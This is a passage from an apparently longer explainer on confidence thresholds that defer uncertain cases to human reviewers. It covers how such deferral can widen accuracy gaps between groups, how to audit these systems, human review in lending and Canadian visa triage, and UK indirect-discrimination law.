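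*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) attributes the widening accuracy gaps to uncertainty being concentrated in under-represented groups. That can explain why a system defers more of their cases, but it can't by itself explain a fall in accuracy. If a group's uncertain cases were mostly mistakes, removing them would raise the model's accuracy for that group. Accuracy falls only if the model is more accurate on the group's deferred cases than on those it keeps.

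### Comparison with a system that ignores groups

A group can lose out even if its own accuracy rises, as happened on MultiNLI. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compare each system with a "group-agnostic reference", which keeps the same total number of right and wrong answers but picks them at random, without regard to group. The two therefore have the same average accuracy and can differ only in how that accuracy is distributed between groups.

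If a group has R right and W wrong answers before deferral, and the system keeps a share a of everyone's right answers and a share b of everyone's wrong ones, the group's accuracy under the reference is

aR ÷ (aR + bW).

The lender's system keeps 835 of 960 right answers, so a is 0.87, and 75 of 140 wrong ones, so b is 0.54. Group B has 60 right answers (R) and 40 wrong ones (W). If the system kept right and wrong answers at these overall rates in both groups, accuracy among the kept cases would be 71% for group B and 94% for group A. The actual figures are 50% and 95%, so the threshold lowers group B's accuracy by 21 points.

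On all five datasets, the real system did worse for the worst group than the reference did. Jones and colleagues also derived a condition that a system must meet to match the reference at every threshold. When the model is right more than half the time in both groups, a worse group with several times the other's error rate must also have at least that many times the other's share of cases near 50% confidence. Group B's error rate is four times group A's, so its share of these cases would have to be at least four times as large. Equal deferral rates would therefore not protect group B, which needs more deferral than group A, aimed at the cases that the model gets wrong.

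### When a stricter threshold helps or hurts

Jones and colleagues also proved a theorem about when raising the threshold helps a group. The theorem requires the group's margins to be spread symmetrically around their average and their distribution to be "left-log-concave", which means that the logarithm of F never curves upwards to the left of that average. Bell curves and even mixtures of two bell curves of the same width meet the second condition.

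Under these conditions, raising the threshold never lowers a group's accuracy if the model is right at least half the time before any deferral, and never improves it if the model is right less than half the time. For example, suppose the margins in each of two groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the model starts at 80% accuracy in one group and 40% in the other, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 lifts the first to 93% and lowers the second to 32%.

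A model that has learned that men are rarely blond can easily miss most of the blond ones, even on a yes-or-no question, and on CelebA the worst group's accuracy started below 50%. The theorem does not cover every case of harm. Group B's accuracy starts at 60% and still falls, so its margins cannot meet both conditions. The worst groups in the Waterbirds and X-ray data also started above 50%, but their margins had a long tail of confident mistakes, and as the system deferred more, their accuracy rose at first and then fell.

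### Training for the worst-off group

Since the trouble starts with unequal accuracy before deferral, Jones and colleagues tried to reduce that inequality in training. Standard training minimises the average loss (a measure of error) over all examples, so a model can do well while failing a small group. On Waterbirds, only 56 of 4,795 training photos showed waterbirds on land. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

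minimise over models: max over groups g of (average loss in g).

Models trained this way had much more similar accuracy across groups before deferral. Deferring more cases then consistently raised accuracy in the worst group, at about the same rate as under the group-agnostic reference, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays. The margin distributions also became more alike, even though the training was not designed to do this.

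Group DRO requires a group label for each training example, but not for new cases. A lender may have no record of its past applicants' ethnicity, and a hospital would have to go back through its X-rays to mark which ones show tubes. Someone must also identify the vulnerable group before training. Training to protect women as a whole, for instance, might not help women whose employment records have gaps.

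### Newer image and language models

Newer models can show the same problem without any training on the task. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three models that classify a photo by comparing it with short descriptions, such as "a photo of a waterbird". They measured confidence as the gap between the scores of the top two answers, and set thresholds to keep about 90%, 80% and 70% of the Waterbirds photos.

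| Model | Overall error at 90%, 80%, 70% | Worst-group error at 90%, 80%, 70% |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 27.9%, 26.0%, 24.6% | 57.2%, 58.9%, 60.8% |
| LAION CLIP | 37.2%, 36.2%, 34.7% | 73.0%, 76.7%, 78.6% |
| SigLIP | 14.6%, 12.2%, 10.3% | 51.2%, 52.3%, 52.7% |

The rise for SigLIP is small and may be due to chance. When the researchers described the birds by species instead, the models became more accurate. Worst-group error was then at most about 31%, and it fell as the models deferred more. So deferral raised the worst group's error where it was above 50% and lowered it where it was below, as the theorem would predict. Even with species names, OpenAI CLIP's worst-group error at the 80% setting was 28.1%, compared with 22.7% under the group-agnostic reference.

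On a second dataset, with everyday objects in six settings such as grass, water and dim light, deferral worked well. OpenAI CLIP's error in its worst setting fell from 18.0% to 6.6% as coverage dropped from 90% to 70%, and no model did reliably worse than the reference. At 80% coverage, using the raw score of the top answer alone as the confidence score cut OpenAI CLIP's worst-group error on Waterbirds from 58.9% to 51.2%, but raised it on the everyday objects from 11.3% to 16.7%. A designer can't rely on someone else's benchmark to pick a fairer score, especially when the benchmark's groups are backgrounds rather than people.

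A language model can keep its error rate low for a group by deferring many more of that group's requests. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial services on 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, deferring those below 90% confidence. Before deferral, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna misunderstood 22% of the English requests and 40% of those in its worst language. Among the requests it kept, the error rate was 5.1% in English and no more than 8.1% in any other language. However, it kept 59% of the English requests and only 27% of the Javanese ones.

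That protection did not extend to another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the error rate among the cases the machine kept reached 29% in Urdu. An organisation that had tested its threshold only on voice requests would not have discovered this.

A medical experiment comes closer to showing why a confidence threshold can miss errors that affect one group. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) gave nine language models 2,364 questions from US medical licensing exams, then repeated them with one added sentence about the patient's sexual orientation or religion. They measured confidence by asking each question ten times and checking how far the answers agreed. When the sentence described the patient as homosexual, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by 3.05 points from 78.4%, but its average confidence fell by only 0.13 points from 91.5%, so a threshold would probably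 have let most of the extra mistakes through.

Part of that fall may come from adding any sentence, since describing the patient as heterosexual also lowered accuracy by 1.40 points. The results also varied by model. OpenBioLLM-70B lost 7.2 points of accuracy, but its confidence fell by 5.5 points, so a confidence threshold would have caught more of its new errors. In one open-ended question, GPT-5.1 switched from the correct explanation of a patient's kidney failure to one involving HIV, which nothing in the case supported, and its confidence stayed high. These models are no longer the newest, but the test is easy to repeat on any model. Because only one sentence changes, differences in the patients' illnesses can't explain the result.

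### Fewer errors without more equal outcomes

Rosenblatt and Witter (2024), in *FairlyUncertain*, tested whether removing doubtful decisions also makes outcomes more equal. They used five standard datasets, including one for predicting whether a person has a high income, and measured statistical parity, which holds when the model gives the favourable answer to the same share of each group. Deferring more cases reduced errors, but the gap in favourable answers between groups sometimes grew and sometimes shrank, much as it did when they deferred cases at random.

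On the income data, the model without deferral had an error rate of 22% and a gap of 18 points. The most accurate deferral method kept 83% of cases and cut the error rate to 18%, but the gap was 19 points. A method that deferred no cases but adjusted the predictions to equalise outcomes cut the gap to 3 points, with an error rate of 23%. Differences in error rates between groups shrank slightly under deferral, from 0.17 to 0.15 on the researchers' scale, but random deferral also gave 0.15.

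Rosenblatt and Witter note that this contradicts a main claim by Cooper and colleagues, who had presented abstention as a way to make predictions fairer. It also differs from what Jones and colleagues found. Their datasets each contained a strong misleading cue, so deferral had an effect in a consistent direction. Ordinary records about income or credit may have no such cue, or several with different effects. And because statistical parity compares outcomes, it can stay the same while one group's errors rise.

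### How to audit the kept cases

An audit needs past cases with known right answers, including cases that the system would defer to a person. The auditor runs the model on all of them and records each answer, the model's confidence and whether the answer was right. In a live system, the auditor checks a random sample of the decisions that the model made alone, because complaints and appeals will reveal only some of its mistakes.

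The main chart should plot each group's selective accuracy against overall coverage. Each point on the horizontal axis corresponds to one threshold, so a vertical line compares all the groups at the same threshold. A second chart below it should show each group's own coverage, because a group can look accurate when the model keeps almost none of its cases. The auditor should mark the threshold in use and repeat both charts separately for cases that should have been approved and cases that should have been refused, so that wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals can be told apart.

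Two comparison lines make the main chart easier to read. One is the group-agnostic reference, calculated from the formula above. The other is a flat line at the group's accuracy before deferral, which is what random deferral would give on average. If the group's curve drops below the flat line, random deferral would have left the model more accurate for that group. If the curve stays between the two lines, the group gains from deferral, but less than it would from an even spread of the same answers.

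A histogram of each group's margins can show the cause. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) separates several sources of poor performance, including noise in the data, a weak model and ranking error, where the confidence score puts cases in the wrong order. An accuracy curve that falls as coverage falls suggests ranking error. Recalibration can't fix this if it keeps the cases in the same order. For group B, it would correct the model's confidence to about 60% on every case, and a system with a 90% threshold would then defer the whole group.

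Small samples are a particular problem here, because every rise in the threshold leaves fewer cases to measure. Group B's selective accuracy of 50% comes from 70 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 61%. That interval includes the original 60%, but this doesn't show that the fall could be chance, because the original figure counts the same 70 cases. A better test compares the kept cases with the deferred ones, where the model was right on 25 of 30, or 83%. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time.

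If a threshold kept only ten of group B's cases and five were right, the interval would run from 24% to 76%. Sahoo and colleagues therefore report no error rate for a group with fewer than 25 kept cases. Even if all 30 of 30 kept cases were right, the true error rate could still be 9%. The auditor should print the number of kept cases beside each point on the curve and stop the curve where that number gets too small. Yao and colleagues, who compared 50 languages with English, also widened their intervals so that the stated confidence level applied to all 50 comparisons at once.

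Wrong labels also matter more at low coverage. Even after group DRO, two MultiNLI groups seemed to lose accuracy when the model kept less than 1% of their cases. Jones and colleagues read the 20 examples the model was most confident about and found that 17 had the wrong label. When only a few cases remain, someone should read the confident errors before attributing them to the model.

The audit also needs repeating when the mix of cases changes. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a single threshold meant to hold errors to 10%. After the mix of easy and hard questions shifted, errors exceeded that limit in up to 47% of trials. If the lender received three times as many applications from group B and nothing else changed, its selective accuracy would fall from 92% to 86%. Each group's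 own curve would not change, so the lender could have predicted the fall from the first audit.

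## Checking what human review does for the people sent to it

Sending a case to a person helps the applicant only if that person decides it well and soon enough. An audit should therefore follow every deferred case to its end and compare the groups. The lender in the earlier example deferred 720 applicants from group A and 300 from group B, and its records might show this:

| | Group A | Group B |
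|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 6 days | 9 days |
| Wait for the slowest tenth | 15 days or more | 41 days or more |
| Extra documents requested, on average | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Gave up before a decision | 36 (5%) | 45 (15%) |
| Approved, as a share of those decided | 479 of 684 (70%) | 153 of 255 (60%) |
| Approved, as a share of everyone deferred | 67% | 51% |

The approval gap is 10 points among applicants who got a decision and about 16 points among everyone deferred, because more people in group B gave up. The requests for documents may be why. The wait should be measured from the day the person applies and should include the time the lender spends waiting for documents it requested.

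Approval rates don't show whether the underwriters were right, since the groups may differ in the share of applicants who can afford the loan. Repayment records reveal wrongful approvals but not wrongful refusals. To find wrongful refusals, the lender can have a second underwriter decide a sample of files with the same evidence but without seeing the first decision. This also measures consistency. If two underwriters agree on 90 of 100 files from group A but only 75 of 100 from group B, the result for people in group B depends more on which underwriter gets the file.

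The lender should also record what the model would have decided on each deferred case. In the test on 1,100 past cases, the model was right on 25 of the 30 cases deferred from group B (83%). If underwriters got only 80% of such cases right, deferral would make those applicants wait longer for less accurate decisions.

### When one kind of case fills the queue

Designers usually assume that a reviewer's accuracy on a case doesn't depend on what else is in the queue. Pesenti and colleagues tested this by asking people to sort galaxy images into smooth and non-smooth. They recruited 300 people online and kept the 226 who left the browser tab at most once. Each participant sorted 150 images that a learning-to-defer system had deferred, without being told whether their answers were right. Smooth galaxies made up 10% of the images for one group, 50% for another and 90% for the third.

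On smooth images, participants were right 62% of the time when smooth images made up 90% of the queue, 72% when they made up half, and 79% when they made up 10%. The difference between 72% and 79% was not statistically significant. Non-smooth images showed the same pattern, with lower accuracy when they made up most of the queue.

Overall accuracy was 75% in the queue with an even mix and 65% or 66% in the two lopsided queues, but the researchers' test found no significant overall difference between the three. This is probably because participants did worse only on the common kind of image. That kind made up 90% of the images in a lopsided queue, so it pulled the raw average down.

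Two known psychological effects could make a lopsided queue harder. The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss things that rarely appear, such as a weapon in luggage or a tumour on a mammogram. It predicts more mistakes on the rare kind of image, but participants in the study made more on the common kind. That pattern fits the test-taker's effect, which is the doubt a student feels about answering "B" again after five in a row. Given their accuracy, participants whose queue was 90% smooth can have called at most about 66% of it smooth, so their answers were much closer to an even mix than the images were.

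Pesenti and colleagues also looked at when participants switched from one answer to the other. In the lopsided queues, a switch was more likely to be wrong after a longer run of identical answers. They present this exploratory result as further support for the test-taker's effect, but the pattern could appear even if runs had no effect on anyone's judgment. In a queue that is 90% smooth, long runs are more often runs of "smooth", and a run of "smooth" can only end with the answer "non-smooth", which is usually wrong there.

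If underwriters react in the same way, applicants are most at risk in a queue where most people deserve approval, because an underwriter who expects a more even mix would refuse some of them. The study can't show how large that effect would be, because the participants were not experts and the researchers had removed the images that human annotators disagreed about most. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed. An organisation could also add some routine cases to the queue, though this takes up reviewers' time.

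### Underwriters and software during the pandemic

Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, studied American car loans before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic to test whether people decide better than software when the data become unreliable. Lenders' software typically approves some applications, rejects others and sends the rest to a credit analyst, for instance when the data are incomplete or a Social Security number doesn't match an address.

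Software and analysts normally get different applicants, so a simple comparison of their loans would mislead. Khoei found credit scores at which the chance of an automated decision jumped by 16 to 24 percentage points. These cutoffs were 720 at Nissan's finance arm and 660 and 700 at Volkswagen's. Borrowers just above and just below a cutoff had similar incomes and other characteristics, so a gap in their default rates probably reflects whether software or an analyst made the decision.

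Among 179,968 loans near these cutoffs, automated and human decisions led to similar default rates before the pandemic. Afterwards, automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within 12 months, 9.1 points within 24 months and 14.3 points within 36 months. The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size, because only 2.7% of loans in the sample defaulted within 36 months, and the method scales up a small difference at the cutoff to estimate the effect on the minority of loans that switched between automated and human decisions there.

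A broader comparison gave smaller figures. At lenders that automated every decision, the 36-month default rate rose by 2.6 percentage points more than at lenders that used both methods. The extra defaults were concentrated among people with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the value of the car.

Khoei's explanation is that government relief had temporarily raised credit scores, and the software treated those scores as if nothing had changed. Underwriters made smaller and shorter loans, which suggests they noticed the new risks. But a smaller loan is easier to repay, so the lower default rate doesn't prove they were better at picking borrowers. And because the data include only approved loans, an underwriter who wrongly turned away many reliable people would still look good.

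Lenders with underwriters could not send them many more cases. The automated share of their loans fell by only 2.6 percentage points, according to Khoei because existing staff were at capacity and new staff take a long time to train. A lender that plans to send more cases to human reviewers in a crisis needs to have spare reviewers beforehand.

### What loan officers add to an AI recommendation

A Chinese small-business lender relied on loan officers until 2020, then on AI alone, and brought officers back in mid-2023. Its AI model now uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. The company randomly assigns each application to an officer, who meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision.

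Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The average profit was CNY 13,153, compared with an estimated CNY 12,109 if the company had followed the AI's recommendations. Despite the higher average, officers reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans.

The estimate assumes that each borrower would have been just as likely to default on the AI's terms. Officers lent 27% more than the AI recommended, and most of the difference in profit came from loan size. Borrowers benefited, paying 14.5% interest on average instead of the 18.2% the AI recommended and getting about eight more months to repay.

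Officers added more value when they recorded information the model lacked, such as a family's willingness to help or an explanation for a lawsuit. Recording such information was associated with roughly CNY 220 to 460 more profit per CNY 100,000 borrowed. Profit was CNY 600 to 1,000 lower when officers had conflicts of interest, such as a shared hometown or pressure to catch up with colleagues' approval numbers, and CNY 230 to 1,470 lower when they showed signs of tiredness or distrust of the AI.

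Some borrowers also owed money to other institutions, which made their files complicated. Chen and colleagues counted such files among the signs of distrust, because software handles that kind of information better than people do. Officers added less value on those files, so a person won't necessarily do better on a case that is hard for a model.

Because every application at this company goes to an officer, the study can't show what would happen if officers received only the doubtful ones. It does include some applications that the AI would have rejected and officers approved. But China's privacy law bars the company from keeping the files of applicants it finally rejects, so nobody can check whether those rejections were right.

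### Canada's visitor-visa triage

Canada's system for visitor visas can help an applicant but cannot refuse one. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, began using it in 2018 for online applications from China and India and extended it to the rest of the world in January 2022, according to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026).

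Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, uses interviews with officials to describe the steps. Rules written by experienced officers first pick out complex files, such as those that suggest a criminal record or need an extra document. A model then sorts the remaining files into three tiers. The system approves eligibility for Tier 1, the simplest files, which means that the applicant meets the visa requirements. Officers decide eligibility for Tiers 2 and 3. They also check every applicant's admissibility, which covers matters such as security, crime and health, and make the final decision.

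Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* gives approval rates by tier, but only up to 28 January 2020, before the department updated the models and extended them to other countries. Judging today's system would require current rates, split by nationality. For a related system handling visitors' requests to stay longer, IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* reports that officers approve most of the files that the tool doesn't approve.

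IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that the system can assess routine files for eligibility 87% faster. That figure covers only the eligibility step. If the step used to take an officer ten minutes, it might now take little more than one, but an applicant who waits two months for the admissibility check would barely notice. The figure also doesn't measure the wait for people in Tiers 2 and 3.

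#### Whether officers know the tier

Officially, officers don't know how the system classified a file. According to *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), the department's impact assessment says that officers will not know the triage rules or receive the system's analysis. But Nalbandian found that officers were told not to reopen eligibility on Tier 1 files without new information, so they must be able to recognise those files.

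Officers can then infer a good deal about the other files. Each day the department sends 10% of Tier 1 files to officers as if the system had not approved them, to check whether the officers agree. If 50 of every 100 files are Tier 1, five go into this blind check and the other 45 arrive with eligibility already approved. An officer who opens one of the 55 files that arrive without approval can be about 91% sure that the system did not approve it, but can't be sure whether it is Tier 2 or Tier 3.

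IRCC trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. The training is sensible, but it suggests officers can often tell when a file wasn't automatically approved. A better test of whether this affects their decisions would be to give some officers a random sample of Tier 2 files with no sign of the system's decision, give other officers similar files in the usual way, and compare refusal rates.

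Up to February 2020, officers in the blind check agreed with 99% of the system's approvals, so the system rarely approved someone an officer would have refused. The check doesn't measure how many people with routine applications the system sent to Tier 2 or 3 for no good reason.

#### What applicants can find out

To prevent fraud, IRCC doesn't disclose the rules that route applicants' files. Refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask the department to reconsider, but an immigration lawyer told New Canadian Media that they have no formal way to challenge the triage classification. She also said that the records they can request contain no simple note of whether automated triage played a part (New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*). But according to Meurrens Law, an officer's internal notes often contain clues to which software the department used.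 Applicants' last resort is the Federal Court, which held in 2024 that using algorithms to process applications is not in itself unfair.

Many applicants turn to each other instead. Das and colleagues collected about 3,200 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration and closely read the roughly 5% that concerned visitor visas. One post described a traveller with a four-hour layover who had reported C$1,500 for his stay and was refused a transit visa for insufficient funds. People used such cases to try to work out how much money would be enough.

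The posts also show what people can lose while they wait. One woman applied for her parents and brother to visit in the summer, and the department refused them. She then became pregnant and applied again for her parents, hoping they could help when the baby arrived in November. She feared that a second refusal would count against them later. Others had job offers or weddings that depended on a date. The official assessment rates the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", but its score does not measure such losses. Reddit users are not typical applicants, and their posts don't show that triage caused these delays.

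### How a system that only approves can disadvantage people

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 900 in each meet the requirements. The system approves 600 from the first group and 200 from the second, all correctly. Officers decide the rest and wrongly refuse one in ten of the eligible people they see.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people sent to an officer | 300 | 700 |
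| Eligible people wrongly refused | 30 (3.3%) | 70 (7.8%) |
| Average wait, at 2 weeks for the system and 10 for an officer | 5.2 weeks | 8.4 weeks |

Eligible people in the second group are more than twice as likely to be refused, even though the system made no mistakes and the officers treated both groups alike. The gap grows if officers are also more suspicious of files the system passed over.

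The department's examples of routine applicants include someone Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years. A first-time visitor can't meet that condition, however strong the application. If officers used to refuse people from some countries too often, fewer people from those countries will meet it today. A parliamentary committee concluded in 2022 that racial bias had contributed to low approval rates for French-speaking African students, according to New Canadian Media. That inquiry was about study permits, and no comparable independent review has examined the newer triage system.

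The department argues that automation frees officers to spend time on complex files, so people in Tiers 2 and 3 might be better off with the system than without it. Comparing their waits and refusal rates before and after its introduction would show whether they are. An immigration lawyer quoted by New Canadian Media points to internal figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application. If that is right, officers have not used the extra time to read individual files at length.

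### Which decisions come back as training data

Deferral can fix a shortage of data if the results of human decisions are fed back to the model. In the earlier example, the lender deferred 140 people from group B because of missing records. Only approved applicants produce repayment histories, so if underwriters approve 84 of the 140, the lender will eventually have 84 new histories to learn from. If they approve 14, it will take six times as long to collect as many.

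Even a large number of approvals can mislead the model. Suppose the 84 people repay 95% of the time because the underwriter saw applicants' rent receipts and turned away those who had missed payments. If the lender stores the thin credit file and the repayment but not the receipts, the model will learn that people with thin files nearly always repay. It may then start approving applicants whom the underwriter would have refused. The lender therefore needs to save the evidence the underwriter used, in a form the model can read.

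A lender could also approve a small random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse, and accept the losses to find out who repays. Because a default would also harm the applicant, the sample should include only loans where that harm would be manageable.

Canada's visa model learns from officers' past decisions, but this data shows only what officers decided, not whether those decisions were right. If officers wrongly refuse many first-time visitors from one country, more data will teach the model that these applicants are likely to be refused. It will then keep sending them to officers, whose refusals will seem to confirm the pattern. Das and colleagues say an official review endorsed retraining the model every three months. This would make the model reflect changes in officers' behaviour sooner, whether or not they were improvements.

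The choice of training files can also keep data about some groups scarce. Nalbandian reports that the department left low-quality and incomplete applications out of the data for its first models. This makes a model easier to train, but a group whose members often have incomplete papers will then be rare in the data, no matter how many of them officers approve.

Feedback also takes time. After the pandemic began, lenders could not retrain their software on the new conditions until borrowers had repaid or defaulted. The gap Khoei found between automated and human decisions narrowed over the next three years. She attributes this to retraining on newer data, although she did not observe the lenders updating their models.

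### When the reviewers change

A routing rule that relies on an estimate of human accuracy can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. In Pesenti and colleagues' study, accuracy stayed steady over the 150 images, but the study covered only a single short session. At the Chinese lender, officers added less value at peak hours and on working days around national holidays. If group B's applications tend to arrive at busy times, its members will get worse decisions even from fair-minded officers.

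Pay can change reviewers' behaviour too. In July 2024 the lender began assessing its officers partly on the quality of approved loans, such as their default rate. Chen and colleagues found that officers then made better use of what they learned from applicants and that conflicts of interest did less damage than before, but that tiredness and distrust of the AI did more. An estimate of officers' accuracy from June would have been wrong by August, too high for some cases and too low for others.

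New staff also need time to learn. Chen and colleagues left out loans from the second half of 2023 because officers were probably still learning to work with the AI, and they excluded officers who had approved fewer than 100 loans in 2024. An organisation auditing its own decisions can't leave out people who applied while staff were still learning, or whose officer had approved few loans.

An organisation can track such changes by keeping a set of past cases with known answers, balanced across groups, and adding a few to each reviewer's queue every month. Reviewers should not be able to tell them apart from live cases, and the organisation should replace them before anyone starts to recognise them. If accuracy falls on only one group's cases, the organisation should retrain the reviewers or reassign the cases before it changes the threshold.

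## Deciding whether unequal routing is justified

A lender that defers 30% of applicants from group B and 8% from group A may have a good reason for the difference. The argument against the lender has four premises.

1. People whose cases are alike in what matters to the decision should go through similar procedures.
2. The procedures on the two sides of the threshold differ in something that matters to applicants, such as the wait or the risk of a wrong refusal.
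3. The worse procedure falls more often on one group.
4. The lender could achieve its aim in a less unequal way at a reasonable cost.

If all four are true, the lender should change something. But each is open to a serious objection.

### Objections to the four premises

The lender could answer the first premise by saying that a single threshold is equal treatment, because every applicant faces the same 80% line and the system never uses ethnicity. The US government takes a similar view of discrimination law in general. Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, holds that equal treatment "guarantees equality of opportunity, not outcomes", according to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026).

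However, a confidence score partly measures how much the model has learned about people like the applicant. A shop that charges everyone the same price per kilo still overcharges some customers if one of its scales reads too high. Similarly, a lender that applies the same confidence threshold to everyone still treats group B applicants unequally if its model reports 75% confidence for them when it is right 90% of the time. The comparison works less well when records are missing. A lender that knows less about someone has a reason to ask more questions, so the first premise applies only if the lender could easily have found the missing facts.

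The lender could dispute the second premise by saying that review by a person is a benefit. An underwriter can accept rent receipts that the software ignores, and many people would rather deal with a person. Whether applicants gain depends on what the system would have decided without review. Suppose the lender defers 100 applicants who would all repay. The model alone would have approved 70 and refused 30, and underwriters approve 80% of each group. Underwriters then approve 24 people the model would have wrongly refused, but wrongly refuse 14 it would have approved. Approvals rise from 70 to 80, but everyone waits, and the 14 are worse off than they would have been without review.

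Groups matter to the third premise because deferring people by a shared trait can burden the same person repeatedly. A system that deferred as many people at random would impose the same three-week wait, but rarely on the same person again and again. If five lenders each deferred a random 10% of applicants, someone who applied to all five would have a one in 100,000 chance of five deferrals. If all five defer people with thin credit files, the same person may wait every time, and a landlord who checks the same file may hesitate too.

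The fourth premise concerns alternatives, which cost money and can increase errors. Some would also help nobody, such as closing the gap by making group A wait as well. A useful alternative has to lighten group B's burden, and its cost depends on what causes the gap. If the lender has enough past cases with known answers, recalibration is cheap, and the lender has little excuse for the 9 points of the gap that come from miscalibration. It might defend part of the 12 points due to missing records by showing what those records would cost to obtain. The 1 point due to ambiguity is the easiest to defend.

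### A loan applicant and a defendant

For example, a woman in group B applies for a car loan. Her credit file is thin, so the system defers her case to an underwriter, who approves it three weeks later. Underwriters approve about 85% of applicants like her. A colleague in group A who earns the same salary and is no more reliable at paying bills gets an answer in a minute.

The two applicants are alike in the ways that matter, and her bank statements would have shown this. Whether the difference in procedure harms her depends on what the model would have decided. If it would have refused her, the review gave her an 85% chance of a loan. If it would have approved her, the review only added a delay and a 15% risk of refusal. The three-week wait does her little harm if her old car still runs, but a lot if a job offer depends on having a car.

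The best alternative may be to shorten the wait rather than change the threshold. If the underwriter spent an hour on her file, the rest of the three weeks went to queueing and letters asking for documents. The lender could ask for rent receipts on the application form and promise a decision within five days. So it can probably justify sending her to an underwriter, but not making her wait three weeks.

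Suppose a court uses software that gives judges a score for each defendant's risk of reoffending, but withholds scores that are too uncertain. Most of its training records are men's, so it withholds women's scores more often. Similar men and women can therefore face different procedures, but it is much less clear that the women's procedure is worse. Judges sentenced everyone without a score before the software arrived, and a woman without one loses only a number that was unreliable for her. She may even benefit, since research on COMPAS, a risk tool that American courts use, found that it placed too many women in its high-risk categories.

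She would still have a complaint if judges took a missing score as a bad sign, much as Canadian visa officers can guess that the system did not approve a file. She might also lose out if the withheld score leaned towards low risk and would have made a harsh judge more lenient. The court could test for both by comparing the sentences of similar defendants with and without scores. Unlike the lender, the court could also withhold every score, which would treat everyone alike but give up whatever accuracy the scores add for men.

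The gap between groups could be the same size in both cases. The loan applicant has the stronger complaint because she would also want the quick answer her colleague got, whereas few defendants would want an unreliable score.

### The steps of indirect discrimination in UK law

Courts ask similar questions in a fixed order. Sargeant and colleagues apply the UK's Equality Act 2010 to an uncertainty threshold in *Unequal Uncertainty*, using hypothetical models for consumer credit and for the risk of reoffending. In both, a person makes every decision. When the model is confident, the person sees its prediction. When it is not, the system withholds the prediction and the person decides unaided, which the researchers call selective abstention. They measure uncertainty by entropy,

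H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the probability of one of the two outcomes. Entropy is 1 when p is 50%, 0.72 when p is 80% and 0 when the model is certain. With only two outcomes, an entropy threshold of 0.72 therefore picks out the same cases as a confidence threshold of 80%.

The Act distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, and with narrow exceptions it cannot be justified. The researchers think a uniform entropy threshold would probably not count as direct discrimination. UK courts have generally required a very close match between the criterion and the characteristic, as there is between pregnancy and being female. Entropy also depends on data quality, conflicting evidence in the file and how well the model fits, so it matches a protected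 characteristic only loosely.

Indirect discrimination is the more likely claim. It has three steps.

The claimant has to identify a neutral rule, meaning a "provision, criterion or practice" that applies to everyone. The threshold is clearly such a rule for both borrowers and defendants.

The rule must put people who share a protected characteristic at a **particular disadvantage**. In the credit case, borrowers from under-represented groups go to manual review more often, wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. The researchers argue that this meets the requirement even if the officer approves the loan. In the reoffending case, they expect the model to be unsure more often about women and people from ethnic minorities, whose sentences then depend more on the individual judge. This disadvantage is weaker because the researchers also accept that an unaided human decision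 is the constitutional starting point in criminal justice. Neither case includes data from a real system, so a claimant would need figures such as the lender's deferral rates.

The organisation can still justify the rule if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Reducing wrong decisions based on doubtful predictions would be a legitimate aim, but the rule serves it only if people working unaided make fewer mistakes on the uncertain cases. The evidence that they do is poor. *Unequal Uncertainty* cites work by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that most people's overrides of an algorithm were no better than random. Sargeant and colleagues describe this work as evidence about lenders, but the people studied were judges setting bail, so the findings are more relevant to the reoffending case.

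Finally, the rule must be reasonably necessary, so a court would look at less discriminatory alternatives. The researchers list recalibration, different thresholds for different groups, and showing the uncertain prediction with a warning. An organisation that rejects these needs evidence that they would not work. If the gap comes from miscalibration, the organisation's position is especially weak because it could have corrected the model. Different thresholds also carry a legal risk, since setting a person's threshold by race or sex may mean treating them less favourably because of it. That would be direct discrimination, which the organisation could not justify.

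Unlike private lenders, police forces and other public authorities must also consider in advance how their policies affect equality. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The breach did not depend on proof of actual bias. According to *Unequal Uncertainty*, the duty starts when a force buys a system, so a force that never asks the supplier about calibration within each group is unlikely to meet it.

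### Showing an uncertain prediction with a warning

The researchers compare selective abstention with what they call selective friction. Under selective friction, the loan officer or judge always sees the prediction, with a yellow flag if the model is unsure. For example, a loan officer might see "high risk of default" with a yellow flag.

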